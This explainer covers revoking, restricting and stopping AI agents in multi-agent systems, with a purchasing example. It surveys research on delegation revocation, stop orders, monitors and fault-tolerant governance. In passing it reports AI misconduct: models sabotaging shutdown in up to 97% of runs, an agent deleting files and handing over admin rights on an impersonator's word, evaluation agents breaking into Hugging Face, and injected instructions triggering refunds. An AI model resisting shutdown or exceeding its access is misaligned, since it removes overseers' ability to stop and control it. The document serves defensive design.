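Token limits cap what a revoked agent can still do, but that agent may have passed its authority on to others. If the company withdraws the planning agent's authority, the payment agent should stop too, because its only authority to pay suppliers came from the planning agent. The supplier-checking agent should keep working for billing.

### Finding the agents that lose their authority

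Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, describe a system that signs and records delegations between agents, along with a rule for such cases. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a root. Revoking a link should stop the agents that a root could reach before the cut but can't reach afterwards, and no others:

T(e, G) = reach(G) − reach(G − e)

Here G is the delegation graph, e is the link to cut, and reach(G) is the set of agents that some chain connects to a root. An agent is in the target set T only if every chain leading to it uses e.

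To see how this works, add two agents to the purchasing department. The supplier-checking agent delegates searches of public company registers to a records agent, and the payment agent delegates foreign payments to a currency agent that the bank runs. The graph then contains these chains:

- Company → planning agent → payment agent → currency agent
- Company → planning agent → supplier-checking agent → records agent
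- Company → billing agent → supplier-checking agent → records agent

If the company cuts its link to the planning agent, only the third chain survives. The table compares VERA's rule with two simpler ones. The first, cutting the whole branch, stops every agent below the cut. The second, revoking within the company, stops only the agents below the cut that the company runs.

| Agent | Surviving chain | VERA's rule | Cutting the whole branch | Revoking within the company |
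|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Payment | None | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Currency | None | Stops | Stops | Keeps working (wrong) |
| Supplier-checking | Through billing | Keeps working | Stops (wrong) | Stops (wrong) |
| Records | Through billing | Keeps working | Stops (wrong) | Stops (wrong) |

Over-revocation stops an agent that still has authority, which interrupts legitimate work. Under-revocation leaves an agent active after it has lost its authority, which is a security failure. Revoking within the company causes both problems here, but it is still common because most permission-management systems cover a single organisation.

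The calculation has to run separately for each permission. If only the planning agent allowed the supplier-checking agent to read price quotations, the revocation should end that permission, even though the supplier-checking agent keeps checking suppliers for billing.

### Revoking several links at once

Suppose the company finds that the supplier-checking agent is faulty and cuts its links from both the planning agent and the billing agent. If the governance agent calculates the effect of each cut separately, it treats the other link as intact and finds that the supplier-checking agent is still reachable. Both calculations therefore return an empty set of agents to stop, and combining them leaves the supplier-checking agent running even though no chain to it remains.

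The governance agent therefore has to either remove both links from the graph before working out which agents are still reachable, or remove the first link before calculating the effect of removing the second. The error comes from running both calculations on the original graph.

Liu and colleagues measured this error on randomly generated graphs. They drew 39,991 batches of two to four links that led into agents with several delegators. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches, and five agents in the worst batch. They chose batches likely to cause the problem, so ordinary revocations would probably go wrong less often. But a company responding to a break-in is likely to cut several links to the same agent at once.

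### Keeping a record of who granted what

A list of current permissions doesn't contain enough information to apply VERA's rule. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export. In the first version, the agent's authority comes only from a managing agent, which the organisation authorized. In the second, the organisation has also authorized the exporting agent directly. Current permissions are the same in both versions, but if the organisation revokes the managing agent's authority, the export has to stop in the first and may go ahead in the second.

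Choi and colleagues proved that this problem grows quickly. In a chain of ten agents, there are 45 possible shortcuts, such as a direct delegation from the third agent to the seventh. Adding any of them leaves everyone's current permissions unchanged but can change who keeps the permission after a later revocation. The same list of permissions is therefore consistent with 2⁴⁵ different sets of delegations, about 35 trillion. A record that distinguishes them needs only one yes-or-no entry for each possible link, or about 125 kilobytes per permission for 1,000 agents, before adding signatures and dates.

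Language models can't make up for a missing record. Choi and colleagues gave four models pairs of cases with opposite correct answers. With only a short extract from the history, the models answered both cases correctly in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they did so in 15 or 16. In a similar test with GPT-5.6, the two extracts in each pair were identical, so the model could not have told the cases apart by reasoning.

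The record also has to specify what happens when the company restores an agent's authority. Under one rule that Choi and colleagues analyse, the old links below the agent stay in the record, so the payment agent would regain its authority as soon as the planning agent did. Under another, the system deletes those links on revocation, and the planning agent has to delegate again. Deletion is safer for payments, since whoever reinstates an agent months later may not remember all the old delegations.

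### How VERA performed

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows built with the agent toolkit LangGraph. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisations.

When a shared agent lost one delegation but still had another, VERA kept it working in all 320 trials, while cutting the whole branch stopped it every time. Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, cutting the whole branch stopped exactly the right agents 36% of the time. Limiting revocation to one organisation did so 49% of the time, but missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation.

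VERA's perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows its own definition of a correct answer. The repeats were also nearly identical, so the 500 traces represent only 25 different situations, which the team designed. VERA's survey of public code is better evidence that sharing is common. Of 47 workflow graphs from 28 applications by other developers, 31 contained an agent or step with several incoming links. But those graphs show how work flows rather than who granted authority, and the two may not match.

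Other organisations also need a way to check the result, so that the bank, for example, doesn't have to take the company's word that its currency agent has lost all authority. In VERA, the delegating organisation signs each link, and the organisation that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. If someone leaves a surviving link out of the evidence, the lists no longer match. The system rejected all 260 attempts to hide a link and all 500 revocations from parties with no right to issue them. For a graph of 2,000 agents, checking the evidence took about half a second per revocation.

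This evidence covers only the revocations that have reached the bank. VERA doesn't deliver the notices, and it can't resolve a contradiction between two lists signed by the same organisation.

### When one delegation isn't enough

VERA's formula treats an agent as authorized as long as any one of its delegations survives, but some policies require several. Suppose payments above $8,000 need authority from both the planning agent and a budget agent. Revoking either delegation should then stop the payment agent from making those payments, but under VERA's formula the remaining delegation would still authorize them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that policies requiring all delegations, or a set number of them, need a different calculation.

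*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* covers both types of policy by listing the smallest sets of roots that are enough to authorize a piece of work:

- If either A or B is enough, the sets are {A} and {B}.
- If the work needs both, the only set is {A, B}.
- If any two of A, B and C are enough, the sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}.

The work can continue if at least one set is still complete. Losing A ends the work in the second case but not in the first or third. The trust policy has to state which case applies, because the delegation graph alone doesn't show it.

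*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that looks stricter. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, and the system refuses an action if anything above it in the chain has been revoked. The reason given is that agent systems often queue work, so a helper may start a job after someone has cancelled the task it belongs to. In five tests of this situation, DelegateGuard blocked the helper every time, while a fixed list of permitted tools never did.

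The supplier-checking agent can keep working under this rule. In DelegateGuard, each grant has at most one parent, so the agent can hold one grant from the planning agent and another from the billing agent. Revoking the first leaves the second intact. Builders may find separate grants easier than analysing the whole graph, but the agent has to present the right grant with each request. Otherwise it could use the billing agent's grant to finish a job that the company cancelled when it revoked the planning agent.

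### Work already under way

Even if the governance agent stops the right agents, jobs they started earlier may continue elsewhere. Suppose the company has two roots of authority, with the head of purchasing authorizing the planning agent and the head of finance authorizing the billing agent. The head of purchasing leaves, and the company wants to end everything that runs on that person's authority. It cancels the planning agent's tasks, revokes its token and shuts down its program. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* explains why none of these steps proves that nothing more will happen:

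| Step | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's status is "cancelled" | The system running the task accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Work in progress, or work already passed to another agent, may finish |
| The issuer has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it, and orders accepted earlier, may still take effect |
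| The program has exited | One program has stopped | A queued message, a scheduled job or an agent on another machine may carry on |

MCP and A2A both treat cancellation as a request, so a confirmation from either doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped. Work can also continue after all three steps. If the planning agent had reserved a shipment of brackets and queued a message to confirm it, another program could pick up the message an hour later and place the order.

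The paper proposes a protocol for reaching what it calls root-scoped quiescence. This means that no new action can rely on the retired authority, and that the company has accounted for every relevant action accepted before the cut-off. In the purchasing department, it would work like this:

1. The company records that it has retired the head of purchasing's authority. From then on, nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The same record fixes the list of systems to check and the messages still in transit.
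2. The protocol finds everything that relies on the old authority, including tokens, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations.
3. Each system that can carry out a protected action, such as the bank's gate, installs a "fence" that refuses any later attempt under the old authority. It issues a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the fence went up.
4. The protocol matches every message sent with a record that the receiving system accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Without this check, two systems could each report that they had no work left while a message was travelling between them.
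5. Shared work can continue under the head of finance's authority if that authority is enough by itself. The system makes a fresh decision and records the change, and the remaining job can't grow in the process. Merely relabelling a job isn't enough.
6. Each system signs a report, and a separate program combines the reports into a verdict.

The possible verdicts are "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate". If the shipping company's queue still contains the planning agent's message, the answer is "not quiescent". If the shipping company won't reveal what is in its queue and can't install a fence, the answer is "indeterminate", because no program could reliably tell from outside whether the queue is empty or holds a live order. The protocol never treats a timeout as success. Someone at the company has to phone the shipper, cancel the reservation or accept the risk.

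A test program ran 17 cases, and all ended as the designers had specified. In the most informative cases, an agent had already scheduled an action. Cancelling the task didn't prevent the action in either of two cases, and retiring the authority without a fence didn't prevent it in the one case tested. Retiring the authority and installing a fence blocked the action in both cases tested, and the fence also held after a restart and against a program that had loaded its records before the revocation. Two cases with missing evidence ended as "indeterminate". A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the testers had altered.

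The tests ran on local software, with no real bank, queue or outside agent, so they support the protocol's logic more than its practicality. Few outside services may agree to install fences or sign reports, which could make "indeterminate" the usual answer. The guarantee also fails if the list in step 1 omits a route to the bank. Quiescence doesn't undo payments that the bank accepted before the fence was in place.

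### What an agent has already read

If the supplier-checking agent has read a confidential price list and saved a summary, it can still use the summary after losing access to the list. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* raises the question of what should happen to results agents have already derived from such data. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), summaries, saved plans and rules based on a source can still influence later decisions after the source is removed. Each summary, plan or rule therefore needs its own check.

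In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to work out what a revocation reaches. Their example is a forged invoice that says to send all future payments to a new bank account. An agent saves a summary of the invoice along with the invoice's revocation counter, which is 0. When the owner discovers the forgery, the counter goes up to 1. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the summary and the software detects that the numbers don't match, so it stops relying on the summary's stored label and checks the text again as if it were new.

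The software makes this comparison when an agent uses a memory, so it doesn't have to find every copy at the time of revocation. It also keeps the current counters separate from saved copies of the agent's state, because restoring an old copy would otherwise bring the forged instruction back. Hu and colleagues haven't built the system yet. Their design prevents an agent from acting on revoked information but doesn't guarantee that the information stays secret.

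Existing memory software often lacks such a check. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five agent-memory systems with revoked policies and their replacements. One of the revoked policies let a single reviewer approve a software release. None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the new policy replaced the old one, and one recorded it but didn't pass this information to the application.

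Shen and colleagues then tested two systems that had marked the old policy as revoked but still returned it. Both systems ranked the old policy above its replacement, and agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%, because the text they received didn't indicate which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the agents saw them lowered the rate to zero. One of the two systems normally applies this filter, but the researchers had switched it off for the test.

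These trials concern outdated rules rather than secrets. In the purchasing department, an agent that remembers an old $25,000 limit would do little harm, because the bank's gate would block the payment. A remembered price list is a bigger problem, since no gate can make the agent forget it. The company can delete the agent's memory or replace the agent with a fresh copy, but the agent may already have passed the prices to another agent. Limiting what an agent can read is more reliable than withdrawing the information later.

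### Restricting agents before revocation

A company may suspect an agent before it has enough evidence to revoke the agent's authority. If the planning agent opens a quotation that appears to contain planted instructions, the payment agent still has valid credentials and may pay whatever the planning agent requests. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes restricting the agents downstream of a suspect one without revoking any agent's credentials.

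Their system separates what an agent received through delegation from what it may use at the moment. The permissions it may use are the overlap of three sets:

E = D ∩ C ∩ K

D contains the permissions the agent received through a particular chain. C contains those allowed by the current mode of that branch of work ("normal", "restricted" or "jail"). K contains those the policy allows given the condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. Because E is the overlap of these sets, a change in an agent's condition can remove permissions but never add any beyond D. If a suspicion about an agent turns out to be false, the agent can get its permissions back without a new grant.

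Khan and Syed work through an example in which an agent may read and write. Applied to the payment agent, their rules would give these results:

| Situation | Look up orders | Send payments requested by the planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| All agents appear normal | Allowed | Allowed |
| The planning agent is suspect | Allowed | Refused |
| The planning agent's status is missing or out of date | Allowed | Refused |
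| The payment agent has read a suspicious document, and its branch is in jail mode | Only if the jail rules allow it | Refused |
| Only the billing agent is suspect | Allowed | Allowed |

The system can also reassess agents further up the chain. If the payment agent reads a suspicious document, the system reassesses the planning agent's work on the same branch, but not its unrelated tasks. Likewise, the system could restrict the supplier-checking agent's work for planning while letting it keep working for billing. A restriction therefore disrupts less work than an emergency stop.

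Khan and Syed present worked examples but no experiments. Their system relies on other software to detect suspect agents, so it can't help if that software misses an attack. As with trust scores, an attacker could also trigger false alarms to hold up payments. The company also has to decide which agents' problems should affect which actions. If the rules are too broad, one bad quotation could stop the whole department, and if they are too narrow, the payment agent could keep following a hijacked planner. "Jail" mode only limits permissions, so the company needs a separate sandbox to isolate the program itself.

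## Stopping agents and overriding their decisions

An agent with restricted permissions keeps running, so a person or the governance agent sometimes has to override it by cancelling one of its decisions or stopping its work altogether. If the payment agent tries to pay the same invoice twice, finance only needs to block the second payment. If an attacker controls the agent, finance has to stop everything it does.

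### The range of orders

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build a graduated set of interventions, from slowing an agent down through pausing and isolating it to terminating it. Companies that use the agents should then match the intervention to the severity of the problem. In the purchasing department, the range might look like this:

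| Order | When it fits | What it interrupts | Who may undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | A single request breaks a rule or looks wrong | That action only | A finance reviewer, if the rules allow the action |
| Slow the agent down | It is unusually busy, but no single action looks harmful | The pace of its work | The person on duty |
| Pause | Someone suspects a fault or an attack but isn't sure | All the agent's new actions. It keeps its unfinished work. | The person on duty, after finding a false alarm. Otherwise a finance manager. |
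| Isolate | There is strong evidence of an attack, and investigators want to examine the agent | Its messages, tools and network connections. The program may keep running. | A finance manager and the security team together |
| Terminate | The company has confirmed the fault, or isolation has failed | The program and any unsaved work | Nobody can resume it. A finance manager may approve a fresh copy. |
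| Halt the whole system | Several agents are affected, or nobody knows how far the problem has spread | Every agent, including the healthy ones | The heads of finance and security together, in stages |

All six orders restrict the system. A person may also want to override the system to allow something, such as a payment that breaks a rule. That adds a permission, so it should need the same approval as a policy change. If someone replaces an agent's decision with a different one, such as buying from another supplier, the replacement should go through the same checks as the original.

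Orders can also overlap. Suppose finance pauses the payment agent and the security team then isolates it. If finance lifts its pause, the isolation should stay in force. A simple way to do this is to record each order separately and let the agent work only when no order still applies.

### Stopping without causing damage

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop needs its own design. Anyone can safely stop an escalator in an emergency, but abruptly stopping a chemical plant can release the heat and pressure that the process was containing. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power.

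Agents need both immediate termination and a controlled stop. Suppose the payment agent has sent $8,000 to the bracket supplier but hasn't recorded the payment. If finance terminates it then, the order looks unpaid and a replacement agent may pay again. In a controlled stop, the agent would accept no new work, record the payment and then exit. Finance can't trust a hijacked agent to follow these steps, so the gate should cut off its access at once and a separate program should check with the bank whether the payment went through.

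Stopping an agent also can't depend on its cooperation. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions. In a different test that used realistic, harmless situations, the rate was about 16%. Withdrawing the agent's credentials or closing its connection stops it whatever the model writes, unless the agent has found a way around those controls. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

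Other agents obey people who have no authority over them. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. Stop orders should go to the gate as signed commands, because an agent can't reliably tell who wrote a chat message.

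### When a stop leaves work running

Most toolkits for building agents come with ways to pause for approval, cancel a job or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested them in six toolkits: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs contained no language model, so any failure came from the toolkit. Each program recorded when an action, such as sending an email, took effect.

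| Order | What a user would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | Nothing sensitive happens until someone decides | In all five toolkits that can ask before an action, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause |
| Reject | The action doesn't happen | In the same five, it had already happened |
| Resume | The agent doesn't repeat finished work | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action |
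| Cancel | Work in progress stops | In all six, an action could still take effect after the toolkit reported the cancellation |
| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline | In four of the six, the action took effect anyway |

CrewAI is missing from the first two results because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

The failure during approval happens because toolkits run several branches of a job at once to save time, and a pause stops only the branch that asked for approval. If the planning agent asks finance to approve an order and confirms the order to the supplier in the same step, the confirmation goes out while finance is still deciding. A faster reply wouldn't help, because the toolkit finishes the whole step before anyone can answer.

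Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request did. None of the 331 actions due in later steps on parallel branches did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A builder can therefore avoid much of the problem by placing each irreversible action after its approval in the same chain.

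Cancellation can fail when a toolkit stops waiting for a tool but can't interrupt it, so the tool finishes its work in the background. Whether this happens depends on details that the person pressing "cancel" can't see, such as the programming language and how the toolkit runs the tool.

### Why the gap rarely shows

These failures are uncommon in everyday use because current models tend to look up several things at once and then act one step at a time. Khan checked this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for shops and airlines. In 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval, neither GPT-4o nor Claude combined that action with a harmless look-up.

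This behavior depends on the task, however. Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent steps that both had consequences, such as releasing software and telling the team about it. GPT-4o requested both steps at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause combined requests. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other calls in 95 of 100 runs. A company that relies on its model's behavior would have to check it again with every new model.

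In the main experiment, four live models worked on three tasks chosen to provoke the problem, using a LangGraph workflow that ran the approval request and the action in parallel. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), the action took effect while the workflow was waiting for approval. This happened every time a model requested the approval and the action together, as the workflow's design would predict. The 18% rate therefore measures how often these models make such requests on these tasks, and is little evidence of how often failures would occur in ordinary business use.

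### Enforcing the stop at the tool

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to release each action before the tool performs it. It follows four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that someone has rejected, even if the agent asks again.
- It releases the same action only once.
- It refuses everything from a cancelled run, including late requests from tools still working in the background.

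With SoundGate in place, none of the same 1,200 runs let an action through. Each check took about a millisecond, and branches with nothing to approve kept working. Khan designed both the gate and the tests, and a working gate that holds every action should let none through. The more useful result is that one program fixed the failures Khan targeted in all six toolkits without changes to the toolkits.

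Like Salas's central service, SoundGate can't stop a tool that bypasses it, for instance because a developer forgot to connect the tool. Khan had the operating system block the tools' network connections to anything but the gate, so an unconnected tool fails visibly. SoundGate also can't recall a payment it has released, and it sets no deadline for the person deciding. Khan added a timer that rejects an action if nobody answers, which suits a payment better than leaving it on hold indefinitely.

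### Stopping the agents below

The gate blocks everything from a cancelled run, but helpers may be working in separate runs. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a post from March 2026, criticizes a risk-management profile for AI agents from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as if there were only one agent to stop. According to the post, an agent may already have delegated tasks, shared credentials and started parallel work, and stopping it does not stop the agents it started.

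The profile calls for automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses a set threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards that prevent agents from getting around either. It also recommends that a person review an agent's work after a certain time or number of calls, or when the agent requests something outside its assigned scope. The profile grades autonomy from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where users only observe. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* reports that systems at the top two levels need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions.

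The Stanford post objects that such reviews come too late, because an agent may make the important decisions before it reaches a threshold. This is true of payments, which need approval in advance. But Perez cites a study in which agents drifted from their task in small steps, and a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. Periodic checks can catch this kind of drift even when each step looks acceptable on its own.

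The post is right about child agents, though its proposed solution comes from its author's own list of 48 controls, and it reports no tests of them. Some of those controls would help, including saving the agent's state when it stops and blocking messages from a compromised agent to others. To stop the planning agent and its helpers, the governance agent could work in this order:

1. Block new delegations from the planning agent, so that it can't start more helpers during the stop.
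2. Save its list of current tasks, then pause it.
3. Use the delegation graph to find the tasks that depend on it, and tell the gates to refuse their actions.
4. Pause the payment agent, but let the supplier-checking agent continue its work for billing.
5. Cancel queued and scheduled jobs, and get proof that the work has ended, as described in the previous section.

Deochake's heartbeat credentials do part of this automatically, because helpers lose access soon after the agent above them stops signing.

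### Automatic stops and human confirmation

An automatic stop can halt an agent before its next payment, while a person may need half an hour to read the evidence. But a person can find out that a sudden burst of payments is normal for the end of the month. OpenAI's new response rules combine automatic stops with human review.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that earlier warning signs should have triggered a faster response. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents in an evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

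Under the new rules, a monitor reads the models' reasoning and actions and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company is also building a way to end evaluations when nobody answers the page, and tools to halt them by workload, type of agent or task. The long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

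These rules make a pause the default when staff are uncertain. They will work only if "false alarm" is strictly defined. In June, staff knew which agent had caused the alert, but that didn't make the activity safe. Before calling an alert a false alarm, a reviewer should have to show that the agent was allowed to do what it did.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, so an hour to raise the alert and make a decision would have been fast enough. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. An hour would be far too long for the payment agent, which can send money in seconds. For payments, the system should pause automatically and let a person decide what to do next.

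### The cost of false alarms

Harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly stops harmless ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and one of them is harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- Harmless runs stopped: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Harmful runs stopped: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

The company stops about 100 harmless runs for each harmful run that occurs, or about 111 for each harmful run it catches, so fewer than 1% of its stops are justified. If staff spent 30 minutes on each alert, the reviews would take about 50 hours a day, or full-time work for six people. People who approve requests all day also tend to stop reading them.

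Adding a second check, as Claude Code's classifier does, would help only partly. At that classifier's rates (0.4% false alarms and 83% detection), the monitor would still stop about 48 harmless runs for each harmful one it caught. (Anthropic measured single actions instead of whole runs, so the comparison is rough.)

The false alarms matter less if the first order is cheap to undo. With 111 mistakes for each success, an automatic order is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than 111 times the cost of one mistake. The costs below are invented:

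| Automatic order | Cost of one mistake | Harm it has to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run for a quick check | $10 | $1,110 |
| Terminate the run and repeat the work | $500 | $55,500 |
| Halt the department for a day | $20,000 | $2.2 million |

If a harmful run could lose one payment of up to $10,000, an automatic pause is worthwhile but automatic termination isn't. A run that could delete the company's only copy of its accounts might justify immediate termination, since the possible loss is much larger.

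Once someone confirms an attack, alarms on related runs are more likely to be correct. Suppose a planted invoice hijacked one run, and 20 other runs read the same invoice. If two of them are harmful, the monitor would on average flag 1.8 harmful runs and 0.18 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct. The company could reasonably pause all 20 at once and terminate any that the monitor flags. A graduated system therefore starts with a brief automatic pause and uses harsher orders as the evidence improves.

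The monitor would still miss one harmful run in ten. Payment limits and the supplier register have to contain the damage from those.

### Keeping the power to restart separate

Many people should be able to pause the payment agent but few should be able to restart it, because a mistaken pause delays some payments, while a mistaken restart can let a hijacked agent resume making them. If one permission covered both, the company would have to reserve it for the few people it trusts with a restart, and a warehouse worker who noticed a suspicious order would have to find one of them to pause the agent. Separate permissions also prevent an attacker from restarting the agent with a stolen pause credential.

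The people whose work has stopped are under the most pressure to resume it. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July 2026, repaired it, and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, before it understood the wider significance of the warning signs. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's revised response plan treats approving a restart as a separate decision and will specify who can make it.

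However, if restarting is too slow, people will hesitate to stop anything. The person on duty should therefore be able to lift a brief pause after finding a false alarm, as in the table of orders. After anything more serious, someone outside the team that runs the agent should approve the restart. That person should ask:

- What caused the problem, and has anyone fixed it?
- Has the company replaced the agent's credentials and removed planted text from its memory?
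- Which payments went through before the stop? Without this information, a toolkit that repeats finished steps could pay a supplier twice.
- Can the agent start with a lower limit, such as $500 a payment, until it has run normally for a few days?

### Rehearsing a stop

People often don't use a stop that is available. Perez reports that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. In February 2026, riders at a Boston-area station walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. These accidents are a reason to give staff practice, though two cases can't prove that the campaign made the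 difference.

A rehearsal should test both the software and the people. Khan's method of recording when each action takes effect works well for the software:

1. Set up a copy of the purchasing department, using the test bank account and fake supplier files from the daily revocation test.
2. Start a job with a payment awaiting approval, an email to a supplier in the same step, a task for the supplier-checking agent and a transfer scheduled for an hour later.
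3. Let the job finish once without interruption. If the email never goes out in this run, its absence after a stop proves nothing.
4. Repeat the job for each order, from rejecting the payment to halting the whole system. Note when the screen reports that the work has stopped.
5. Check the test bank and the mail server for anything that took effect after that time, and keep checking until the scheduled transfer is due.
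6. Restart the agents and look for duplicate payments.
7. Try to restart them with a credential that only permits stopping, then send a stop order from an unauthorized account. The system should refuse both.

To test its staff, the company can send the person on duty an unannounced test alert at night and measure how long they take to decide and pause the agent. Some of the alerts should be false alarms, so that staff also practise lifting a pause. The company needs to repeat the software tests whenever it updates its toolkit, changes its model or connects a new tool.

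## Guarding against a faulty or compromised governance agent

Stop orders, revocations, payment limits and contact rules work only if the governance agent passes them on, so an attacker who controls that agent can switch off most of the protections around the other agents. A bug in its software can do the same.

### What a compromised centre can do

If an attacker takes over the payment agent, the damage stays within that agent's permissions, which cover single payments of up to $10,000 to accounts in the supplier register. An attacker who takes over the governance agent can change those permissions, and could also register an unknown agent, keep a revoked one working, block the real payment agent and alter the records to hide all this.

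Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, studied this problem in SAGA, where owners write the contact rules and a central Provider applies them. They carried out 16 attacks from a compromised Provider and sorted the harm into six categories. In the purchasing department, these might look as follows:

| Harm | Example | What remains after a repair |
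|---|---|---|
| Keeping legitimate users out | A new purchasing manager can't register | The manager may stay locked out, because SAGA allows each person one account and the corrupted one occupies the place |
| Hiding who is responsible | An agent joins with no verified person behind it | The company has to verify every user again or compare all accounts with the identity service |
| Leaking private data | An attacker copies staff email addresses and passwords | The attacker still has the data |
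| Blocking control of an agent | Finance revokes the payment agent and receives a confirmation, but nothing changes | Finance can revoke it again but can't undo what it did in the meantime |
| Allowing forbidden contact | A blocked supplier's agent reaches the planning agent | The block works again, but the supplier may already have confidential information |
| Preventing permitted contact | The planning agent can't reach the payment agent | Contact resumes, but some payments are late |

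The false confirmation is especially dangerous because finance would stop looking for an agent it believed it had revoked. Laws and colleagues propose reinstalling a compromised component from a trusted copy, which ends the attack but does not undo the damage listed in the last column.

### Replicas that have to agree

One defence is to run several copies of the governance agent, called replicas, and accept a decision only when enough of them agree. The number needed depends on how the replicas can fail.

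If replicas can crash but never send false information, a system needs 2f + 1 of them to keep working when f are down. The remaining f + 1 form a majority. Any two majorities share at least one replica, so every new decision involves a replica that has a record of the previous one. To survive one crash (f = 1), the system needs three replicas.

A replica under an attacker's control can also give false answers, or different answers to different agents. Engineers call such arbitrary behavior a Byzantine fault. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why tolerating f faulty replicas of this kind takes 3f + 1:

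1. Out of n replicas, f may never answer, so the system has to be able to act on n − f answers.
2. The silent replicas may be honest ones with slow connections. In that case, f of the replicas that did answer may be lying.
3. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which have to outnumber the f false ones. So n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f, and the smallest such number is 3f + 1.

Suppose the company has revoked the payment agent and every honest replica has recorded this. The bank's gate queries three replicas to check whether the agent is still authorized. One is slow, one returns "revoked", and the one the attacker controls returns "valid". The gate can't determine which answer is true. With four replicas, if one is slow and another returns a false answer, the gate still receives two correct answers and only one false one.

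The replicas also have to process requests in the same order, or an honest replica might answer before it has processed the revocation. In Castro and Liskov's algorithm, a lead replica gives each request a number, and the replicas exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that they have the same request under that number. Each then carries out the request and replies. The requester accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent it, since at least one of them is honest. If the lead replica stalls, the others replace it.

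Laws and colleagues propose protecting both the Provider's database and the software that applies its rules in this way. As long as at most f replicas of each are compromised, the system prevents wrong decisions rather than detecting them later. But the messages this requires take time, and throughput for the most common type of request fell to about 1% of normal.

The delay for a single request matters less. In a test with agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider in the United States, setting up contact between two agents took 2.452 seconds, compared with 0.323 seconds normally. The agents then talked directly, so the delay didn't recur with every message. The language models took 8.3 seconds to schedule a meeting, 18.6 for an expense report and 34.3 for a blog post. The extra 2.1 seconds lengthened the scheduling task by about 23% and the blog post by 6%. A purchasing department with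 four agents would hardly notice, but a marketplace where thousands of agents meet could run out of capacity.

These performance tests replicated only the database, so a complete version would be slower. But some of the slowdown may come from the team's choice of database, BigchainDB, which uses blockchain software. Castro and Liskov used their algorithm to build a file system that was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. The two tests measured different kinds of work, but the gap suggests that a purpose-built governance agent could do much better than 1%.

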